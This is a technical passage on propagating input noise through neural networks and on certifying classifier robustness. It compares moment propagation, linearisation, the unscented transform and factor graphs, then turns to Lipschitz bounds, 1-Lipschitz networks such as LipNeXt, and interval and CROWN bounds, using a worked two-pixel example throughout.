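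To test the full algorithm, Wright and colleagues ran networks on 75,000 noisy inputs at a time and compared the moments of the outputs with the computed ones. They began with random networks of four and eight layers, both fully connected and convolutional, and repeated each experiment 200 times. On average, the sampled variance was 0.7% to 1.6% larger than the computed one. They then trained a convolutional network on MNIST and added noise with random covariances to its test images. For each of the ten logits, the sampled mean was within 0.1% of the computed mean on average, and the sampled variance was 0.1% to 0.9% larger.

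These errors are close to the limit of what the test can detect, since 75,000 samples determine a Gaussian's variance only to about 0.5%. The covariances between logits, which also affect the margin, were about as accurate on average but varied more between trials. None of these comparisons covers the tail. A computed variance can be correct to within 1% while the probability of a rare label change is wrong by a large factor, as in the example at (0.6, 0.7).

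### Keeping only the variances

A layer with n units has an n × n covariance matrix, which is too large for many image networks. *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks* (Gast and Roth, 2018) avoids the full matrix by propagating only the variances and treating the units in each layer as uncorrelated.

Treating noise as independent can give a badly wrong output spread when units share noise, as pixels in a row do when an image has banding. It understates the effect of the shared noise on a sum, or overstates it if weights of opposite sign cancel the noise.

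Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, compared ways of estimating the output distribution of small networks with four ReLU layers, which identify iris flowers from four measurements. They calculated how much probability each estimate shared with the true distribution, which they approximated with a million samples. At σ = 0.1, the overlap was 26% for variance-only moment propagation and 97% for Wu and colleagues' approximation, which keeps the covariances. A Gaussian fitted to 100 noisy samples reached 81%.

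*Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* also found the variance-only approach far less accurate than methods that use a full covariance. However, the variance-only approach used a separately trained network, so the missing covariances may not explain the whole difference.

### Linearising each layer

If each layer acts as a fixed matrix near the clean image, the covariances become cheap to keep. Titensky, Jananthan and Kepner (2018), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Networks Using Extended Kalman Filtering*, took this approach from the extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing system from noisy measurements. They treat the layers as time steps and update the covariance by

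Σ_ℓ = F_ℓ Σ_(ℓ−1) F_ℓᵀ + Q_ℓ,

where F_ℓ is the Jacobian of layer ℓ and Q_ℓ represents errors in the network itself. Without Q, the result is the first-order covariance JΣJᵀ. For one MNIST image with σ = 0.05, the computed standard deviations were very similar to those from 5,000 noisy copies.

An estimate of the flip probability is better without the term Q. Titensky and colleagues estimated Q from how much each layer's values varied over 10,000 other images, so it measures how much images differ from one another. That variation was so much larger than the sensor noise that, with Q included, the outputs for six different noise levels were almost identical.

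Petersen and colleagues use the same linearisation and call it stable distribution propagation. They proved that for a single ReLU unit with a Gaussian input, no other Gaussian overlaps more with the true output than the one linearisation gives. For example, at (1, 0.5), the true output of the two-pixel network's second unit is exactly zero in 8% of draws and follows the original Gaussian in the rest. Linearisation keeps that Gaussian and so reproduces 92% of the probability exactly, whereas moment matching shifts and narrows it to get the mean and variance right.

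The largest overlap does not guarantee an accurate flip probability. When a unit's mean input is negative, the best choice by this criterion is a constant zero, which is why the first-order estimate was too low at (0.6, 0.7). The theorem also covers only one unit, so Petersen and colleagues relied on experiments for whole networks.

In those experiments, linearisation did slightly better than Wu and colleagues' approximation on the iris networks, with an overlap of 98% at σ = 0.1 and 87% at σ = 1. An overlap of 98% still leaves 2% of the probability in the wrong place, about as much as the whole flip probability of the two-pixel image. They also ran a ResNet-18 on 500 CIFAR-10 images and compared the predicted distribution over classes with one from 5,000 noisy samples. The table gives the total variation distance, which is the largest error in the probability of any group of classes:

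| σ | Linearisation with covariances | Linearisation, variances only | Moment matching, variances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.0031 | 0.0211 |
| 0.05 | 0.0114 | 0.0216 | 0.0243 |
| 0.10 | 0.0367 | 0.0490 | 0.0435 |

Linearisation with covariances was the most accurate method at every noise level, but its error grew about fiftyfold from the lowest level to the highest. Moment matching, which drops the covariances, had a larger error at low noise, but that error changed much less as noise increased. At σ = 0.1 it became more accurate than linearisation without covariances, as one would expect if noise at that level switches many units on or off.

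Petersen and colleagues object that moment matching shifts the mean away from the network's output on the clean image, which gives poor predictions for networks trained in the usual way. Some shift is expected, because the average output over noisy images differs from the output on the clean image. Wright and colleagues kept the covariances and computed accurate means for an ordinary trained network, so the poor predictions may come more from dropping the covariances than from matching the moments.

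Linearisation also handles Cauchy noise, which has outliers so extreme that its mean and variance do not exist. Moment propagation cannot represent such noise.

### When the linear approximation holds

Diamzon and Venturi (2025), in *Uncertainty propagation in feed-forward neural network models*, worked out the error of linearisation for leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero. If a unit's clean input is h and the noise changes it by w, the error in its output is

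(slope at h + w − slope at h) × (h + w).

The error is zero unless the noise moves the input across zero, and it is small if the input only just crosses. In the two-pixel network, these errors account for the 0.013 shift in the margin's mean.

Each later layer passes the errors from earlier units through its weights and adds new ones. Diamzon and Venturi sampled the total error in networks with 1, 5 and 20 layers and found it more concentrated around zero in the deeper ones. They attribute this to errors that tend to cancel. Their networks mapped 31 numbers describing one function to 31 describing another, so the finding may not hold for image classifiers, whose training pushes classes apart.

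They also derived a formula for the full distribution of each output when the noise is spread evenly between −β and β, and compared it with 100,000 samples. For β of 1 or more, the sampled distributions were no longer fully symmetric and in places had heavier tails than predicted, though the predicted means, variances and correlations remained accurate. In the two-pixel network, too, the predicted tail was inaccurate even though the moments were accurate.

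### Adding doubt about the network itself

A network's output is uncertain partly because of sensor noise and partly because different training runs produce different networks. Valdenegro-Toro, de Jong and Zullich (2024), in *Unified Uncertainties*, combined both sources of uncertainty by propagating input noise through several versions of a network, such as the members of an ensemble. With M versions, linearisation needs on the order of M network runs, while sampling N noisy inputs needs N × M.

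In tests on the Two Moons problem, the boundary between the classes stayed clear under linearisation as the noise increased, but became ragged under sampling. The linearised mean is the network's output for the noise-free input, whatever the noise level, so the clear boundary is not evidence that linearisation is accurate.

With linearisation, raising the input noise also failed to increase the estimated input uncertainty, and increased the estimated model uncertainty instead. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues' definitions can explain this. They define input uncertainty as the variation between the mean outputs, and model uncertainty as the average of the computed variances. Under linearisation, the noise affects only the computed variances, so its effect is counted as model uncertainty. A user who wants the effect of sensor noise can use JΣJᵀ directly.

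### Using a few chosen inputs

The unscented transform replaces derivatives with a small set of chosen inputs. A common version for an image with d pixel values uses 2d inputs, each moving one value up or down by σ√d. Running the network on them gives an estimate of the output's mean and covariance. Titensky and colleagues note that even versions that use fewer inputs need at least d + 1 runs, which is 785 for an MNIST digit and 3,073 for a CIFAR-10 image.

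On the two-pixel network, each of the four inputs moves one pixel by 0.35. None of them switches a unit, so the transform gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the first-order rule. The steps are much larger in large images. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.05, this version would change a single value by 2.8, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

The 2023 factor-graph study compared the transform with linearisation and with its own method. A factor graph is a diagram of variables and the relations between them, which engineers use to estimate a robot's position from many sensors. In principle, every layer can be a variable, but this required too much computation for ResNet18. The researchers therefore linked several sampled inputs directly to the network's output and used a nonlinear least-squares solver to find the output covariance. They used four inputs because using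 more than four or five improved the result little.

They measured how far each method's covariance was from a sampled one on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is zero when the two match:

| Noise | Unscented transform | Linearisation | Factor graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.05 | 10.2 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| σ = 0.05, blurred | 10.0 | 0.037 | 0.0002 |
| σ = 0.2 | 45.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
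| σ = 0.2, blurred | 10.6 | 0.50 | 0.029 |

Blurring correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, as in-camera processing does. The factor graph had the smallest error throughout, although its lead over linearisation was not statistically significant for weak, unblurred noise. Without blur, quadrupling σ raised the noise variance 16-fold and linearisation's error more than 250-fold. The large steps described above may be one reason for the transform's poor results. The available factor-graph software ran only on CPUs. The comparison covers only covariances, not how well any of these methods estimates a flip probability.

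### Closed forms for one ReLU layer

In *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem (2018) derived exact formulas for the mean and variance of the output of a network with one ReLU layer between two affine layers. The mean formula holds for any Gaussian input, but the variance formula requires the inputs to the ReLU units to have mean zero, which no ordinary image satisfies.

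This restriction matters because the variance of a ReLU unit's output runs from zero to s² depending on the mean of its input. Bibi and colleagues hoped the restriction would matter little, since adding a constant to a random variable does not change its variance, but adding a constant to a ReLU's input does change the variance of its output. The zero-mean formula gives both units of the two-pixel network an output variance of 0.043 instead of 0.125 and 0.109. The estimated flip probability is then 0.036%, about sixty times too low.

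Bibi and colleagues treat a deeper network by keeping one ReLU layer and linearising everything before and after it. On LeNet with MNIST images, the sampled variance was between 0.37 and 0.62 times the computed variance, depending on the logit. When Wright and colleagues applied the same method to their own MNIST network, the sampled variance was 1.4 to 1.7 times the computed variance. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the variance, so a fixed correction factor would not repair it.

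The mean formula is more dependable. Bibi and colleagues added one fixed harmful pattern and weak Gaussian noise to each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. From the mean logits alone, they predicted that AlexNet would change its label for 38.62% of the photographs. With the pattern but no noise, it changed its label for 38.70%. This tests the effect of the pattern far more than that of the noise. The mean logits also give only one label per image. In the two-pixel example that label is A, although 2.28% of noisy copies get the label B.

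### Choosing by cost

The methods differ mainly in how they treat switching and in what they spend on covariances:

| Method | ReLU units | Covariances | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment propagation (Wright and colleagues) | Averaged over the noise | All | An n × n matrix per layer |
| Variance only (Gast and Roth) | Averaged over the noise | None | About three ordinary runs for ResNet-18 |
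| Linearisation (Titensky and colleagues; Petersen and colleagues) | Fixed by the clean image | All | About one network evaluation per logit |
| Unscented transform | Evaluated at chosen inputs | All | At least d + 1 runs |
| Factor graph | Evaluated at four sampled inputs | All | An optimisation on a CPU |
| Closed form (Bibi and colleagues) | One layer averaged, the others linearised | All, but with means of zero | A formula for every pair of units |

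The n × n covariance matrix is very large for image networks. A convolutional layer with 64 channels at 32 × 32 pixels has 65,536 units, so its covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries and takes 17 gigabytes in single precision. If the pixel noise is independent, most entries are zero in the early layers, because a 3 × 3 filter correlates only nearby positions. The correlations reach further with every layer.

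Petersen and colleagues estimated that a single pass of Wu and colleagues' method would take as much computation as 12,500 ordinary runs in their MNIST experiments. Using that many runs on noisy copies of the two-pixel image would give the flip probability with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, compared with moment propagation's error of 0.23 points, and would require no Gaussian assumption.

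Linearisation takes much less computation, though the full covariance still adds time. In Petersen and colleagues' timings on ResNet-18, processing CIFAR-10 once took 251 seconds with the full covariance, compared with 31 for variance-only moment matching and 10 for ordinary runs. Someone who needs the variance of only one margin can get it from a single backward pass.

### Layers that the formulas do not cover

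The ReLU formulas and the covariance series require an activation that treats each unit separately. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, does not. One can rewrite the larger of two values as

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

and apply the ReLU formulas to a − b. A group of four values then needs two rounds of this, and each round adds another Gaussian assumption. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by replacing the pooling layers of their MNIST network with convolutions. That is no help to someone who has to analyse an existing network. For max pooling over more than two values, Petersen and colleagues used linearisation even in their moment-matching comparison.

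In a residual connection, the variance of the output x + p(x) includes twice the covariance between x and p(x), so moment propagation has to track that covariance too. Linearisation accounts for it automatically, because the Jacobian includes both the skip path and the path through p. Attention is harder for moment propagation because it multiplies noisy quantities together and normalises the weights with a softmax.

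A softmax at the end of the network causes less trouble, because the label depends only on the logits. With many classes, though, even exactly Gaussian logits leave a problem: the probability that one particular logit is the largest has no known closed form. Petersen and colleagues therefore compare the classes in pairs. The probability that logit a exceeds logit b is

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(Σₐₐ + Σ_bb − 2Σₐ_b)),

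which is the calculation used above for the two-pixel margin.

### How much is known about the error

All these results are estimates, and the true flip probability can be higher. In the two-pixel example, it was higher than the moment-propagation estimate at both images under equal noise. Existing theory covers only parts of the problem. The optimality proof applies to one ReLU unit, and the error formula for linearised units depends on which of them switch in a given draw. Wright and colleagues leave a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies to future research.

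If the margin's mean m and standard deviation s are exact, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the probability of a margin at or below zero to s²/(s² + m²). For the two-pixel image this gives 19%, more than eight times the true value. The bound is loose because it must hold for every distribution with the same mean and standard deviation. In a network with several ReLU layers, the computed mean and standard deviation are approximate, so a bound calculated from them is not guaranteed to hold.

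## Bounding output change with a Lipschitz constant

Moment propagation can give a flip probability that is too low. A Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee instead. It is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the margin has a Lipschitz constant of at most L in the L2 norm, a perturbation δ lowers it by at most L‖δ‖. An image with margin m therefore keeps its label under every perturbation of length up to

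m / L.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin and constant, and the smallest of the resulting distances is the certified radius. Many methods compute only one constant for all the logits together. A change of length t in the logits can raise one logit and lower another by t/√2 each, which closes the gap between them by √2·t. The radius is then m/(√2·L), where m is the smallest margin and L is the shared constant. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) uses this formula.

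An L2 certificate gives only a small L∞ certificate. A change of ε in each of d pixel values has an L2 length of ε√d, so an L2 radius of r guarantees an L∞ radius of r/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

### Multiplying the layers

The Lipschitz constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. A matrix's constant is its largest singular value, also called its spectral norm. Adding an offset doesn't change the distance between two outputs, and a ReLU has a constant of 1 because it never increases a distance. The product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant.

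In the two-pixel network, the weight matrix has spectral norm √2. Subtracting one logit from the other is a further layer with weights (1, −1), whose norm is also √2. The product of the norms is 2, so the margin of 1 gives a certified radius of 0.5. This radius equals the exact distance to the label change because the weight matrix stretches every direction equally, including the one that affects the next layer's output.

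A different pair of layers shows what usually happens. Suppose the margin is

0.1 · ReLU(10x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 1.

The first layer is the matrix diag(10, 1), with norm 10, and the second has weights (0.1, 1), with norm 1.005, so the product of the norms is 10.05. But the second layer undoes the first layer's stretching of x₁, so the gradient is never longer than that of x₁ + x₂, and the true Lipschitz constant is √2, or about 1.41. At the image (1, 1), the margin is 1 and the label changes at a distance of 0.71, but the product guarantees the label only within a distance of 0.10.

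Such losses multiply across layers. If each of 20 layers makes the bound 1.5 times too large, the final bound is more than 3,000 times too large. Overestimating the constants of activation functions has the same effect. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) points out that earlier work gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, a constant of 1 when the correct value is 1/4. Over ten sigmoid layers, this error alone makes the bound about a million times too large.

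Power iteration computes the spectral norm of a matrix W without fully decomposing it. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round turns v toward the directions that W stretches most, so ‖Wv‖ approaches the spectral norm. For a convolution, one can apply the filter and its transpose directly instead of storing the huge matrix W.

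For W = diag(10, 1), whose spectral norm is 10, power iteration started halfway between the axes gives a first estimate of 7.1 and a second of 9.9995. Power iteration always approaches the spectral norm from below, which is why the certifiers that Tobler and colleagues criticised gave radii that were too large. The square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is a safe alternative because it is never below the spectral norm. For this matrix it is 10.0002.

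*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) introduced AutoLip, which extends the product bound to any function that software can differentiate automatically. It also introduced SeqLip, which accounts for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up and gave bounds up to eight times smaller than AutoLip's. Both bounds were still extremely large for AlexNet, and the paper left open whether the true constant was large too.

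### Why nobody computes the exact constant

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the margin has a single gradient, and the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest of these gradients. The two-pixel network has four regions, with gradients (0, 2), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), so its constant is 2. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about a million for 20 units.

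*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) uses mixed-integer programming to find the largest gradient norm. Each unit gets a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and a solver can rule out whole groups of on/off patterns at once. In the worst case, the running time still grows exponentially with the number of units.

No algorithm is likely to avoid this for every network. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), computing the constant is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. With three layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. A network whose output never changes has a constant of zero, and any answer within a fixed factor of zero must also be zero. An approximation would therefore show whether the output ever changes, which is itself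 hard to determine. These are worst-case results, and the constant may be easier to compute for a particular trained network.

### Bounding all the layers together

LipSDP, a method from 2019, gives a smaller bound than the product by treating the layers jointly. Take any two inputs, and let Δv be the difference in what a ReLU unit receives and Δh the difference in what it returns. The output moves in the same direction as the input and no further, so

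Δh · (Δv − Δh) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each unit i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L for which some choice of weights satisfies

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² ≥ Σᵢ λᵢ Δhᵢ (Δvᵢ − Δhᵢ)

for all possible values of Δx and Δh, where Δx and Δy are the changes in the network's input and output. The right-hand side is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so ‖Δy‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. The condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Minimising under such a requirement is called a semidefinite programme, and standard solvers can find its optimum.

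For the example with diag(10, 1), LipSDP gives √2, the exact constant. A version that needs less computation uses the same weight for every unit in a layer and gives 5.55, about halfway between the exact value and the product bound of 10.05. For the original two-pixel network, LipSDP gives 2, which cannot be improved.

The choice of weights also affects whether the bound is valid. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) uses a separate weight for each unit because there are known counterexamples to a more general version of LipSDP, which uses a full matrix of weights.

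Abdeen and colleagues use a closely related programme for training, and the time it takes grows with the cube of the number of units, so ten times as many units take about 1,000 times as long. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the computation LipSDP needs as growing exponentially with depth. By either account, LipSDP is impractical for an image network with 65,536 units in a single layer. Abdeen and colleagues also proved that splitting the programme into a separate problem for each layer gives only the squared spectral norms, so the improvement over the product of the spectral norms comes entirely from solving the layers together.

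ECLipsE (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) keeps part of this link between layers with much less computation. It solves a small problem for each layer and passes the next layer a matrix that summarises the result, so the running time grows only in proportion to depth. A faster version replaces each small problem with a formula.

### Constants that hold only near one image

A certificate for one image needs a constant that holds near that image, not everywhere. In 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani extended ECLipsE to use this. For a ball of radius ε around the image, their algorithm works through the layers as follows:

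1. Bound how far each unit's input can move from its clean value.
2. If this range does not include zero, fix the ReLU as always on or always off. Otherwise, allow any slope between 0 and 1.
3. Use these narrower slopes to bound the constant up to this layer, then continue to the next.

The resulting constant holds only inside the ball, so the certified radius is the smaller of ε and m/(√2·L). In the two-pixel example, the method can bound the margin directly, so the √2 is not needed. For the image (0.6, 0.7), the global constant of 2 certifies a radius of 1.3/2 = 0.65, and the true distance is 0.7. Within 0.07 of the image, the second unit stays off and the constant is only 1.41. That gives m/L = 0.92, but the certified radius is only 0.07 because the smaller constant may not hold farther out.

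Local constants can be far smaller than global ones. For a random network with 30 layers and five inputs, the product of spectral norms was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the chosen input had a length of 0.0015. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball around that input, their bound on the local constant fell by many orders of magnitude and approached the gradient's length, which is the lower limit for any valid bound.

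The improvement was smaller for a trained network. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST and penalised large derivatives during training. Its product bound was 236, so a logit margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.03. Local constants made the average certified radius 6.14 times as large. The published algorithm covers only fully connected networks, and they leave convolutional and residual networks to future work.

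The size of the constant also matters when a network's output affects its later input, as in an aircraft that steers by its estimated position. A simple stability test multiplies the network's constant by the largest amplification in the rest of the loop. If the product is below 1, disturbances die out. With an amplification of 0.4, a network whose true constant is 1.41 passes at 0.57, but the same network fails at 4.0 if the loose bound of 10.05 is used. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, note that even an accurate constant makes this test conservative, because a single number doesn't capture how the network and the rest of the loop interact. Their method keeps some of that information, and the size of its final test does not depend on the network's depth.

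### An estimate that does not certify

CLEVER, a score from 2018, avoids these drawbacks by estimating L from samples. It draws batches of random points from a ball around the image, computes the length of the margin's gradient at each point, and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution, which models the maxima of random samples, to these values and uses the distribution's upper end as L. Dividing the margin by L gives an estimated distance to a label change.

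The largest gradient in a sample cannot exceed the true constant, so without the fitted distribution, the value used for L could only be too small or exact. The fit is meant to correct for this, but it includes no information from regions the sample missed. At (0.6, 0.7), samples from the near side of the line x₁ = x₂ would all have a gradient length of 1.41. The estimated distance would then be 0.92, although the label changes at a distance of 0.7.

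Sampling from a larger ball would find the steeper side in two dimensions, but probably not in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. In that many dimensions, less than one part in 10¹⁹⁰ of a ball's volume lies more than half a radius from the centre in any given direction. If the margin steepens only in that region, on the way to the nearest label change, random samples will miss it.

### Why attention has no global constant

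Even the loose product bound fails for standard transformers. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are a softmax of dot products between the token and the others, so they shift when the token changes. If the other tokens are far apart, a small shift in the weights moves the average a long way.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the derivative can grow in proportion to the variance of the other tokens. For example, if three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all trained weights equal 1, the attention average for the first token is 0. A small change t to this token moves the average by about t(2s² + 1)/3, so the stretching factor is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100.

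One way to get a finite constant is to change the attention layer. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) discusses a version that has a finite constant because it computes its weights from the distances between tokens instead of their dot products. The other way is to limit the inputs. Attention has a finite constant if all tokens stay within a ball, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that this isn't very restrictive, since real inputs are bounded. Pixel values are bounded, but the example shows how quickly the constant can grow with the size of the ball, and a finite bound may still be too large to certify anything useful.

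### Networks built to have constant 1

The product bound was exact for the two-pixel network because its weight matrix is √2 times an orthogonal matrix. An orthogonal matrix satisfies WᵀW = I, so it preserves every length and all its singular values are 1. If every layer's weight matrix is orthogonal, the product is 1 at any depth and each layer preserves the distance between two images. Networks with a constant of at most 1 are called 1-Lipschitz, and one ordinary run of such a network gives both the label and its certified radius.

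Ordinary training does not keep matrices orthogonal, so designers build orthogonal matrices from unconstrained numbers. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this. One takes the matrix exponential, I + B + B²/2 + …, of a skew-symmetric matrix B, for which Bᵀ = −B. The result is always orthogonal, and in two dimensions it is a rotation. Another, the Cayley transform, uses a matrix inverse instead of the infinite series, but it cannot produce orthogonal matrices that have −1 as an eigenvalue. *Orthogonium* (2026) collects many such layers in a software library, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of work on these networks.

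The ReLU activation function satisfies the constraint, but it erases any difference between two negative inputs, so the signal shrinks with depth. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs and preserves the length of every vector.

Limiting the Lipschitz constant also stops a network from increasing its margin just by scaling up its last layer, so a larger margin guarantees that the label stays the same under larger changes to the pixels.

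Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. Each LipNeXt block mixes an image's channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some channels one position up, down, left or right. These shifts replace attention and ordinary convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that, for images that wrap around at their edges, a convolution within a single channel preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with its sign reversed. The activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

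At each training step, LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead of rebuilding it. This keeps the matrix nearly orthogonal. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of the exponential series are enough to approximate it. Once per pass through the training data, the algorithm replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

### What the constraint costs in accuracy

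Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two L2 radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1. This table compares their ImageNet results with those of two earlier Lipschitz-based designs. BRONet also has a constant of at most 1 by construction, whereas LiResNet estimates its blocks' constants by power iteration and penalises their product during training. Each pair of figures gives the clean accuracy, then the certified accuracy:

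| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Unconstrained networks passed 85% clean accuracy on ImageNet years ago, so the constraint lowers clean accuracy by at least 28 percentage points even at the smaller radius. Training for radius 1 lowers it by another 16 points. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters and generated training images reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The ordinary VGG-19 that Arora and colleagues trained reached 92.45% clean accuracy but had no certificate.

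Larger models are closing the gap slowly, and mainly in clean accuracy. Doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 0.9 points of certified accuracy at the smaller radius and 1.3 at radius 1. At 1.3 points per doubling, certifying half of ImageNet at radius 1 would take about 21 more doublings. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network kept helping, but deepening it from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy at about 27%.

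Adding training images may help more than adding parameters. Generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points, which brought it within half a point of a LipNeXt model 23 times its size. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

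The constraint itself does not rule out high accuracy. Two photographs that differ by a typical 0.05 per value are about 19 apart at 224 × 224 pixels. One function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 is half the difference between an image's distance to the nearest training photograph of a dog and its distance to the nearest one of a cat. If every cat is at least 19 from every dog, this function separates all the training photographs with a margin of at least 9.5. However, it would label new photographs badly, and it is difficult to find a 1-Lipschitz function that labels them well.

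### Why the constant overstates random noise

A Lipschitz certificate covers every direction, including the worst one, so it underestimates how much random noise can be added before the label changes. At σ = 0.25, noise in the two-pixel image is longer than the certified radius of 0.5 in 13.5% of draws, so the certificate shows only that the flip probability is at most 13.5%. The true flip probability is 2.28%, because most of the longer perturbations do not point towards the boundary.

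The gap between the Lipschitz bound and the typical change in the margin widens with the number of pixels. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d pixel values has a length of about σ√d, so a Lipschitz constant L limits the fall in the margin to about Lσ√d. To first order, however, the margin's standard deviation is at most Lσ. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the bound is therefore at least 388 times the typical change. The bound also omits the attenuation of random noise that Arora and colleagues measured in trained networks.

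Still, weak camera noise can fit inside a certified radius. In the camera-simulation study described earlier, processed photographs taken in good light had noise of less than half a brightness step. Independent noise of half a step has a length of 0.76 in a 224 × 224 image. That is more than five times the radius of 36/255, but it is less than 1, so noise of this strength would almost never change the label of an image that LipNeXt certified at radius 1.

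## Bounding the outputs of every image within a given distance

The Lipschitz certificate for the two-pixel image shrinks from a radius of 0.5 to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, when converted to the L∞ norm. The methods in this section start from the set of allowed images and work out which values each unit can take for images in that set. If the lowest margin they compute is above zero, no image in the set changes the label.

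In the example below, each pixel of the image (1, 0.5) can change by up to ε = 0.4, so x₁ lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.9. On this square, the margin is the smaller of 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂. Its true minimum is therefore 0.2, reached wherever x₂ = 0.1. Because this minimum is positive, every image in the square gets the label A.

### Interval propagation

Interval propagation computes lower and upper bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. If a layer's inputs z lie within r of their midpoints c, then the values Wz + b lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights in W. The ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

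In the example, x₁ + x₂ runs from 0.7 to 2.3 and x₁ − x₂ from −0.3 to 1.3. After the ReLU, h₁ lies between 0.7 and 2.3 and h₂ between 0 and 1.3. The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6, so interval propagation fails to certify the image. The bound is sound, but it combines two values that never occur together, because h₁ is 0.7 only at (0.6, 0.1) and h₂ is 1.3 only at (1.4, 0.1).

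The loss of precision compounds with depth. Applying the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2, twice returns the original vector, but each application makes the intervals √2 times as wide. After 20 such layers, the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as necessary, since the layers together return the input unchanged.

### Linear bounds and backward substitution

Intervals lose track of the fact that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same pixels. Linear relaxation keeps that information by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a number. Suppose a ReLU's input z lies between l and u. If l is above zero or u is below it, the unit is stable: it behaves as a fixed linear function on the whole set. If the range includes zero, the unit is unstable, and the smallest convex set that contains its graph is a triangle. Its lower edges are the lines 0 and z, and its upper edge is

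ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

CROWN, a method from 2018, uses one upper and one lower line for each unit and works backwards from the output:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output by one of its lines, the lower one if its weight is positive and the upper one if its weight is negative. The result can never exceed the true margin.
3. Write the inputs of those units as weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
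4. Repeat until only pixels remain.

This leaves a linear function a·x + a₀. Its minimum over an L∞ box is its value at the clean image minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. For an L2 ball, the Euclidean length of a replaces that sum.

In the two-pixel network, h₁ is stable and equals x₁ + x₂. For h₂, l is −0.3 and u is 1.3, so the upper line is 0.8125(x₁ − x₂ + 0.3). Subtracting it from h₁ gives

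margin ≥ 0.1875x₁ + 1.8125x₂ − 0.24375.

At the clean image the right-hand side is 0.85. The two coefficients add up to 2, so the minimum over the square is 0.85 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.05, which is positive and therefore certifies the label. Most of the improvement over intervals comes from x₁, which now largely cancels out, as it does in the true margin.

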